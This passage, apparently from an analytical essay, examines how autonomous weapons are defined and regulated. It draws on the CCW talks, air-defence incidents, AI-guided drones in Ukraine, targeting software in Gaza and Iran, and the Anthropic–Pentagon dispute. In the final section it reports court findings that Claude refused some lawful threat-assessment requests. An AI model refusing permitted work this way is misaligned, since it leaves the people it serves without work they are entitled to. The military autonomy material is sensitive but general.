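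The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, broadly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. According to Sari, the ICRC explained "select" in 2015 as searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking a target as well as choosing it. The definition has no separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, so a homing missile cannot be excluded on that ground. In its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and for limits on the others.

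### The wording agreed in Geneva

The states that belong to the CCW have negotiated their own characterisation in its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Much of the argument has been about the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". In 2019 the group referred to autonomy in identifying, selecting "or" engaging a target, but its August 2024 draft used "and". If a weapon must do all three by itself to count, an army can exclude it by giving one of the tasks to a person. The text also covers a remotely operated drone that merely has image recognition if any one of the three is enough.

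The chair dropped "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that "select" already included it. Some delegations objected that identification and selection were separate stages, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* described this as one of the most debated issues of that September's session. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), again referred to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Delegates had also discussed defining identification as scanning the surroundings for potential targets and matching a person or object against a stored profile, but the December draft did not include this definition.

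The verb "identify" returned without an agreed meaning, and Sari finds at least five meanings in the group's records. To identify a ship can mean noticing that something is there, confirming that it is the ship the officer had in mind, matching it to a stored profile, writing that profile before launch, or judging that the ship is a lawful target. Officers and engineers write the profile, and the missile matches the ship to it. Sari concludes that drafters should worry less about the words that join the verbs and more about how people and software divide the work.

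Two sentences in the June 2026 draft were meant to distinguish autonomous weapons from others by how specifically people determine the target. Under the first, a weapon counts as autonomous if a person has only determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, it does not count if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Delegates added the second sentence in March 2026, after some had warned that the text might otherwise cover homing missiles that armed forces can use lawfully.

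Most of the disagreement in the last week of talks was about that sentence. Ireland called it a loophole, according to United Nations (2026) transcripts. The Irish delegate argued that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the further a weapon travels and the longer it flies, as happens in the strait once the cruiser has left. Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member of the group. South Korea and Spain thought that putting "specific" in both places was redundant.

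Shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, the chair put his interpretation on record. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" was one that people had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. He also said that the text depended on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on what a system was designed to do.

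This goes further than the Pentagon's "intended", but it doesn't settle whether the anti-ship missile is autonomous. The missile is autonomous if it is ordered to sink any enemy cruiser in a strait, but an order to attack a particular fleet, leaving the missile to pick the ship, appears to take it outside the text, although that is very close to what Lockheed Martin's video showed. If capability is the test, the missile has the same capability on both flights, so a lawyer could argue either side. Türkiye's delegate stressed that the characterisation was descriptive and did not rule out future understandings, and the group will continue its work until 2028, as Anews reported after the convention's review conference in November.

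### Four weapons under five definitions

The table applies the wording of each definition to four weapons to show where the definitions differ. Governments would dispute several of the entries. A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it or drives over it. The missile-defence gun is the Phalanx in its automatic mode, and the anti-ship missile is the LRASM. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target. It compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones and dives into the source of any match without further confirmation from a person.

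| Definition | Landmine | Missile-defence gun | Loitering munition | Anti-ship missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, "higher-level intent" | No | No | No | No |
| US directive | No, it reacts but does not select | Yes, with a supervisor | Arguably yes | No, according to the Pentagon |
| ICRC | Debatable, since it detects a victim but chooses nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GGE, 2026 | No, an existing protocol deals with mines | Yes | Yes | Depends on the order |
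| Gubrud, "autonomy without mystery" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the top and bottom rows have no qualifications, because the British definition excludes everything and Gubrud's includes everything. The objection that autonomous weapons cannot be defined is therefore too strong, since a clear definition is easy enough to write. Governments have not managed to write a clear one that also exempts every weapon they want to keep.

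### A broad definition with listed exceptions

Gubrud proposes accepting the broad definition and negotiating exceptions openly. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann suggested calling a weapon autonomous if it carries out any step of an attack by itself, from acquiring a target to engaging it, and fully autonomous if it carries out all of them. The treaty would exclude some very simple devices as merely "automatic", such as mines, heat-seeking missiles and proximity fuses, which set off a warhead when it comes near something. The list of exclusions could be exhaustive, or it could give typical examples with technical criteria.

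In 2015 Gubrud considered allowing whatever already existed, on the principle of "No guns allowed, except for antiques". He preferred to describe each exempt class and set limits on it. Mines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates could stay out of the treaty because other agreements had addressed them. He wanted to ban outright weapons that search for targets on their own, including the anti-ship missile. The treaty would bar autonomous weapons from searching for a general class of targets or ranking several targets by importance.

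Gubrud and Altmann's most carefully worded exception is for guns that defend against incoming missiles and shells. They would allow these guns only where people are in danger and human reactions are too slow. The gun would have to protect a vehicle or place with people in it, and a supervisor accountable for the gun would need as much information and time to intervene as possible. The gun would have to wait whenever a person could still react, and it could never attack people. Gubrud later added limits on range and a ban on automatically returning fire at whoever launched the attack.

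Navies already operate close to these rules. Horowitz writes that operators of close-in guns normally pick the targets themselves, turn on the automatic mode only when too many threats arrive at once, and have a switch to stop it. But the requirement that people be in danger would rule out the same gun on an uncrewed ship or beside an unstaffed radar station. A government building uncrewed ships would want that requirement removed, and the treaty would then allow autonomous weapons to defend equipment even when no people were in danger.

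The exceptions also bring back some of the difficulty they were meant to avoid. A simple heat-seeking missile follows a hot exhaust, while a more advanced one can form an infrared image of a ship and compare it with a database. The maker of the advanced missile could also call it heat-seeking. To exempt the simple missile and ban the advanced one, the treaty would have to specify how much the software may do with the image. Gubrud and Altmann suggest complexity as one criterion and think it could in principle be measured, but they do not propose a measure. They also want the treaty to include a procedure for clarifying its limits as the technology develops, so governments would be arguing about the list for as long as the treaty lasted.

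States would struggle to agree on a list of exempt weapons. Every state with homing missiles would want them exempted, and a state with none would be promising to give up weapons that its neighbours kept. Several air forces would have reason to refuse a treaty that did not exempt the AMRAAM. Gubrud expects this kind of bargaining and is not troubled by it. He argues that agreeing on a line between permitted and banned weapons matters more than where that line falls.

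He is right that an imperfect line can slow an arms race, provided governments can tell when someone has crossed it. But the position of the line matters a good deal for preventing accidental war. An exception for any weapon that people send against a particular formation would probably satisfy the makers of anti-ship missiles. It could also exempt a swarm of drones sent to watch a rival's fleet with permission to attack, which is close to the encounter that Altmann and Sauer fear most.

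## How control passes from people to machines by small steps

A treaty that exempts listed weapons describes them as they are when governments sign it, but armed forces keep upgrading them. The small steps that arms control researchers fear are often such upgrades, which together could produce a weapon that nobody would have approved at the start.

### From flying to firing

A drone's crew can hand over the flying first. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman noted that nearly all crashes of the Reaper, a large armed drone, had happened while people were landing it, which was a good reason to automate landing. Automation also let one pilot fly several aircraft, so an air force needed fewer pilots. Stealthy surveillance drones received short bursts of commands that triggered pre-set routines, because an enemy can detect or jam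 a continuous radio link. When only the flying is automated, a person still finds the target, decides to shoot and gives the command.

Machines took over tracking mainly because targets became faster. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) trace this change from the Second World War, when US Navy gunners kept an aircraft in their sights by hand and the gunsight only corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and missiles left gunners less time. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies wanted defences that reacted faster, and the Phalanx gun was one of the results. When a radar and a computer do the tracking, the crew can still judge what an object is and whether to shoot at it, but often they see only a symbol on a screen.

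A radar can follow more objects than a crew can, so software begins to propose targets and rank them. The Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. The crew can refuse a target or change the order, if they have time to look at each one. If each drone's software flags a possible target every ten minutes, an operator with eight drones has, on average, 75 seconds to consider each target.

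At the next stage, software prepares the whole attack and waits for a person to approve it. The operator can still refuse. Several close-in defensive weapons, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds, approving an attack becomes little different from having a few seconds to veto it.

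Anderson and Waxman illustrate the last stage with a small armed robot that peacekeepers use to scout a city with snipers. The first version spots a weapon and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. The next version attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which reworked their paper a year later, adds a version that asks permission only when it expects harm to bystanders to exceed a certain level. An enemy could jam or hack the robot's link to the soldier, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the robot follow its own program. Commanders then decide only where and when to send it, and with what settings.

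Rivals add to the pressure. Anderson and Waxman expect that somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, will sell a crude robot that attacks whoever is shooting and ignores civilians. Armies that consider such a robot illegal might still need faster and more autonomous defences against it. But an army can stop short of full autonomy. South Korea designed a sentry robot that could shoot intruders, but when it deployed the robot on its northern border in 2010, the robot only alerted people, who decided whether to fire.

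### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Anderson and Waxman oppose a ban, and gradual change is central to their case. In 2012 they wrote that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably enter the battlefield, but "incrementally, one small step at a time". They said that this gradual arrival, together with the humanitarian benefits of more precise weapons, made treaties banning them "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". In a footnote, they described weapons that gradually "slide" towards autonomy.

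The 2013 version is more careful. It changes the phrase to "one small automated step at a time" and describes automation as inevitable, but says genuine autonomy will probably remain rare for the foreseeable future and depend on special factors such as reaction speed. This weakens the claim that a ban is futile, because governments can more easily give up a weapon that few of them need, but it also makes a ban less urgent.

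Gradual change is a problem for a ban because a ban needs a point at which a permitted weapon becomes a forbidden one. When Anderson announced *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) on Opinio Juris, he argued that weapons that evolve gradually need regulation that adapts gradually too. He and Waxman proposed legal reviews of new weapons and shared standards that would develop along with the technology. They wrote in Lawfare that these standards need not be legally binding. They also wanted the United States to be less secretive about its practice so that other countries could compare theirs.

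Gubrud accepts the premise and concludes that governments must draw a line early. He expects the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category to break down as software makes increasingly complicated decisions "under the rubric of merely carrying out human intentions". The longer governments wait, the more weapons they will also want to exempt. The Phalanx, for example, entered service around 1980, and by 2017 its maker had built more than 850 for over twenty states.

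Regulators can set a limit even when change is gradual, just as a speed limit is useful even though no particular speed suddenly becomes dangerous. Anderson and Waxman make a stronger argument when they say that governments don't yet know what the weapons can do, and that an early ban might rule out some that would spare civilians. But standards that develop along with the weapons may just follow whatever armed forces already do, as Bode and Watts argue has happened in air defence.

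### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. They chose systems from the leading developers of autonomous weapons and covered the period since the 1970s. They deliberately included systems that had shot down airliners, as well as the Phalanx and Iron Dome, which others had called unproblematic.

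For each system, Bode and Watts recorded its history, its upgrades and the tasks it automates. Where they could, they also recorded two rough indicators of how much is left to people, which were the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode and the number of targets the system can handle at once. They drew on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries, think tanks and the press, and they warn that much of this information is vague and that manufacturers may exaggerate. They also rarely know the rules under which crews operate, so crews may seldom use a system's automatic mode even if it has one. They call the entries indicative rather than definite.

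Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it, and that the new job is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do for long periods, which makes it hard to stay alert. Then they may have a few seconds to notice that the software has made a mistake and to stop it. To do so, they must understand how the software classifies targets, have a good picture of what is happening in the air, and have enough time and confidence to question the machine. Bode and Watts regard these as conditions of meaningful human control, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Governments still dispute exactly what it means.

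The catalogue is good evidence that software now does more of the work. It is weaker evidence of what crews do, because a six-second reaction time measures only a machine's capability. Bode and Watts therefore turn to five incidents to examine what crews did.

### What went wrong

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and ships and directs weapons against them. The US Navy had given its captains more freedom to fire after an Iraqi aircraft hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier and killed 37 sailors. The Vincennes's crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter, reportedly sent warnings that went unanswered, and told the captain that it was descending. He decided to fire at 10:51, four minutes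 after the airliner appeared on the ship's radar.

The airliner was climbing, and Aegis displayed this correctly. The mistake seems to have come from the airliner's track number, which Aegis had automatically changed from 4474 to 4131 without the captain realising. The old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked it up would have found a descending plane. A nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and held his fire.

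People made the decision to shoot down Iran Air 655, and they would have done better to believe the display. The case doesn't fit easily with the view that the danger lies in trusting machines too much, and some researchers cite it as an example of "under-trust". Bode and Watts attribute it to the difficulty of working with a complex system under stress, which fits the confusion over the track numbers. But this was an Aegis cruiser's first combat operation, so it is weak evidence about how people lose control gradually over years of routine.

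The Patriot incidents of 2003 are much better evidence. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not respond to the signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and that the friend-or-foe check was unreliable, but the crews' superiors had not told them.

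Automation bias among Patriot crews was largely a result of army policy. After the Gulf War of 1991, officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall share below 9 percent. The army nevertheless became so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced the crews' training and experience. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had long worked on Patriot, thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

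Outsiders do not know for certain which mode the crews were using when they shot down the two other airliners. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, apparently had a Buk launcher without the command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. They had roughly ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors for permission. Iran said its operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, which suggests the crew was using manual mode, because the software would have been unlikely to confuse the two.

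All five incidents involved people working under severe pressure, but only the two Patriot cases clearly show operators deferring to software. Bode and Watts also chose to study failures and have no comparable record of operators noticing an error and stopping an attack. Their cases therefore show ways that supervision can fail, but cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

### How routine becomes a standard

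Bode and Watts also argue that military practice shapes norms, the shared understandings of appropriate behaviour that need not be written down. In their account, an armed force introduces an automatic mode to deal with fast missiles. Its officers get used to a supervisor having a few seconds to intervene, and come to see this as adequate control. When governments later discuss how much control people should have over weapons in general, this arrangement is already an accepted example. Some 89 states operate air defence systems, so many officials have had the chance to get used to it.

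The researchers offer some evidence that officials have settled for little human control. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, "a warm body" at the control station is enough. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British parliament that a human had to authorise weapons release even for systems with an automatic mode, such as the Phalanx. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was also lenient, writing in 2020 that the Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control.

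But the campaign's reasons were that these weapons work within tight limits, shoot at munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. None of these reasons would justify a weapon that searches a town for fighters. To show that routine use of the Phalanx has lowered the standard for such a weapon, Bode and Watts would need to identify officials who cite the gun as a precedent for it, and they do not.

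Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, looks for the same pattern in newer systems. She reports that most loitering munitions appear able to attack without a person's approval, even though manufacturers usually say that an operator stays in control. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, the company said an operator fully performed its missions. Bode also includes software that helps staff find targets, as in Gaza and Ukraine. People still make the final decision but rely on software for part of the reasoning, and she warns that they may be biased towards trusting the machine and towards acting rather than waiting.

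Bode says that governments lowered the standard unintentionally, through decades of separate choices. That isn't quite true of the US Air Force, which publicly described at least one part of the change in its 2009 plan for drones. Anderson and Waxman quote the plan's prediction that people would be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop" for certain decisions.

### Does one step lead to the next?

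A slippery slope argument has to show that each step makes the next one more likely, not just that the same pressure causes both. Fast missiles, for example, gave navies a reason to automate both tracking and firing. If missile speed explains both steps, a navy that had refused automatic tracking would still have had the same reason to want automatic firing, and stopping early would have gained it nothing.

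A weapon is also less likely to become fully autonomous the more steps it has left. Suppose there are four transitions: from automated flying to tracking, from tracking to proposing targets, from proposing targets to attacking once a person says "go", and from there to attacking without anyone's approval. If each is 80 percent likely once the one before it has happened, a drone that only flies itself has a 41 percent chance of becoming fully autonomous (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A weapon that already needs only a "go" has an 80 percent chance. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the argument is a weak reason to forbid an autopilot and a better reason to worry about weapons one step from full autonomy.

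Patriot is the best evidence that one step can cause another. The army trusted the automatic mode, so it trained its crews less, and less capable crews then had to rely on the automatic mode more. Something similar could happen with drones, since a pilot who flies eight of them needs software to point out targets, but neither Bode and Watts nor Anderson and Waxman document a case.

The claim that armies will remove the final human "go" is more speculative. The step would take little work if such weapons are easy to modify, as Gubrud warns, but Bode says only that warring parties "may" eventually use an ability they have. It is plausible that a rival's weapons will force the change, but this too is largely a prediction.

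Small steps towards autonomy have not always led to larger ones. Torpedoes have homed in on ships since the 1940s, and for decades this did not lead to machines that chose their targets freely on land. But until recently computers could not recognise a tank or a person reliably enough, so we can infer little from those decades about whether armies will hold back once the technology allows it. In 2005 the Pentagon cancelled the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile meant to circle over a battlefield and look for tanks, missile launchers or people. Gubrud says the cancellation came amid doubts about the missile's reliability, controllability and legality, and that spending on weapons that find their own targets has since grown. The long-range anti-ship missile has a similar ability to search, so the capability still exists.

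States have also halted a line of development by agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. They signed it for reasons of nuclear strategy, not to preserve human control, but they accepted the limits despite continuing technical pressure to build faster defences.

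Upgrades can also give people more information. Thales, which makes the Crotale air defence system, says that an added infrared camera lets the crew see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. After the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, the US military required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from an air force controller before firing, a rule still in force when Bode and Watts wrote. Hawley said the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives before crews have time to ask for authorisation.

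## What recent wars show about human control

Unlike a Patriot crew waiting for authorisation, drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their weapon just before it strikes, because Russian forces jam the radio signal. Some pilots now control drones through fibre-optic cables, but Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that a cable can be cut. Another answer is terminal guidance, software that steers the drone for the last part of its flight.

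### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which draws on Business Insider reporting, describes how it works. The pilot finds a target in the drone's video and marks it, and the software tracks it and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone keeps flying towards the same target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that steep dives can also break the link, because the drone's antenna loses its satellite.

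Some drones leave the operator a little more control. The LITAVR, an interceptor that attacks other drones, can lock on from up to two kilometres away. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and can still adjust the thrust or detonate the drone during the approach. If the link fails, however, nobody can correct the software's mistakes. A drone's software could, for instance, confuse a marked truck with another vehicle after smoke has hidden it.

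Terminal guidance spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that it came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front in 2026. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres and spot a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and that the ministry wants every drone at the front to have it.

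The most specific figure concerns the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. If so, more than 5,000 strikes with this one type of drone relied on AI.

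None of these figures is a count of attacks in which software chose the target. The ministry has an interest in advertising its technology, the Hornet figure comes from one unnamed source, and "AI-guided" can mean anything from steering to recognising a tank. Zhluktenko mentions the Hornet as a drone with target lock, which suggests that a person had marked the target in many of those attacks. But Rozouvan describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, so the drone may be able to do more than its crews use it for.

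Researchers who have surveyed the field mostly find that people still choose the targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes AI in Ukrainian weapons as still mainly human-in-the-loop. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. But Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls autonomous weapons a battlefield reality that causes casualties in Ukraine every day. He gives no figures for this in his opinion piece, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He is clearly right if terminal guidance counts as autonomy, but the evidence is much thinner if the weapon must also select the target.

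Some drones fall in between, because they have to find the target again after losing contact. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the target area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself, like the missile sent after a particular cruiser. The same expert doubts that operators will disappear soon, since a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or its own side's troops. Long-range drones already do some of this. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the ministry's account of drones that navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment.

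### Reports of drones that chose their targets

Russia's V2U drone may operate under less human control. Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash, says Russian forces used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI driven drone warfare, expert says*, he explains that a crew can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. Under the chair's interpretation in Geneva, that drone would be autonomous, because a person has specified only a class of target. But this capability doesn't establish how crews had programmed the V2Us that hit the petrol stations.

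Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. In what the report called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. The only human decisions were to launch the drones and switch on the mode. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer on Ukraine's side, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He might gain from a reputation for advanced weapons, but he might also have had unusually good access. The article says the test would be the first publicly reported case of its kind, which overlooks the UN panel's report on Libya.

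The article also says Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. That is hard to reconcile with a ministry that publicly promotes terminal guidance, unless the ban covers only the choice of target.

The third report concerns a Russian attack in July 2026. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) relays a New York Times story about a drone with an Nvidia minicomputer. Experts believe the three deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. This is better evidence than one developer's recollection because it comes from an established newspaper and several experts, but the experts are still judging how the drone operated without an account from its users.

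There were only three reports in about two years, compared with thousands of guided strikes. But the reports may not reflect how often such attacks happen, because a drone operating without a link leaves few operator logs or video feeds, as Small Wars Journal notes. It is reasonable to conclude that armies can now build drones that choose their own targets and have probably used some, though how many is unknown.

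Changes in drone control in Ukraine resemble the small steps that arms control researchers feared. Drone pilots first steered all the way to the target, then let software finish the approach, and some now let it search an area. Jamming gave both armies a reason for each step. The steps also share software, since a program that recognises a truck well enough to keep following it has much of what it needs to search for trucks.

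### Lists of targets in Gaza

Software has also changed how military staff decide whom to bomb. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval". The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

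One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of those people would not have been militants, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the errors that involved women.

A second program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said it produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where intelligence staff had previously found about 50 a year.

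The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts support one another, but the officers are anonymous, and outsiders have no records showing how long reviews usually took. Both sides say that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about whether that person did any real checking.

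### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

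Press reports give good support to the claim that outdated data led to the strike. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Walls had separated it from the compound by about 2017, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that a US analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database.

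Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials, including people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said that several preventable failures had combined, among them outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and too much reliance on AI. CNN's account, as summarised by SAN, puts more of the blame on commanders. The Pentagon's systems carried warnings that some Iranian target records were out of date, and three sources said senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

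The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the results of an investigation begun in March had not been released, and Bloomberg's later account relied on anonymous officials. Those officials described outdated data as one of several causes of the strike.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and a war crime, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Washington has denied the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Trump administration had first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

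The AI was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff assemble and assess possible targets. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and people familiar with the inquiry said that Maven cut much of this work to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the target lists, and they started before the war, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. No reliable figure has emerged for how long it took to review a single target in Iran.

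Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

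SAN, citing ProPublica, says Central Command cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. No one on that team reviewed the site in Minab.

Minab is therefore an uncertain case of too much trust in software. Planners have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. Two things seem new in Minab: some staff assumed a program was running a check nobody had set it to run, and the program let them approve targets much faster than before.

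### Anthropic and the Pentagon

During the same weeks, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, were arguing about who may limit military AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, talks broke down that September over the use of Claude on a Pentagon AI platform.

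TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without people. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that operational decisions belong to the military and said the two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The Pentagon held that a private company should not constrain military action.

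In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts. The company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled it "illegal and baseless" in August, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). She decided the case under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

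On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers "any person" able to disrupt the technology, with or without hostile intent. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments and intercepted material about violence.

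Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The request was still pending on 10 November, when Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump had urged the full court to refuse it. The appeals court's decision did not overturn the California ruling, so only one of the two designations remains in effect.

Speaking to Schneider about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Horowitz said that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for Claude to fire weapons, and that Anthropic was worried about a possible future request. He agreed with the company that language models are not ready for autonomous weapons. He added that a model running in a distant data centre can hardly control a weapon that has to work without a data link.

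The dispute is better evidence about a supplier's power to preserve human control. The appeals court treated a company's restrictions as a possible security risk in themselves, so other suppliers may hesitate to insist on similar ones. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both restrictions, it could still have used Claude to help people plan strikes. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. That report concerned the campaign as a whole, not the strike on Minab.

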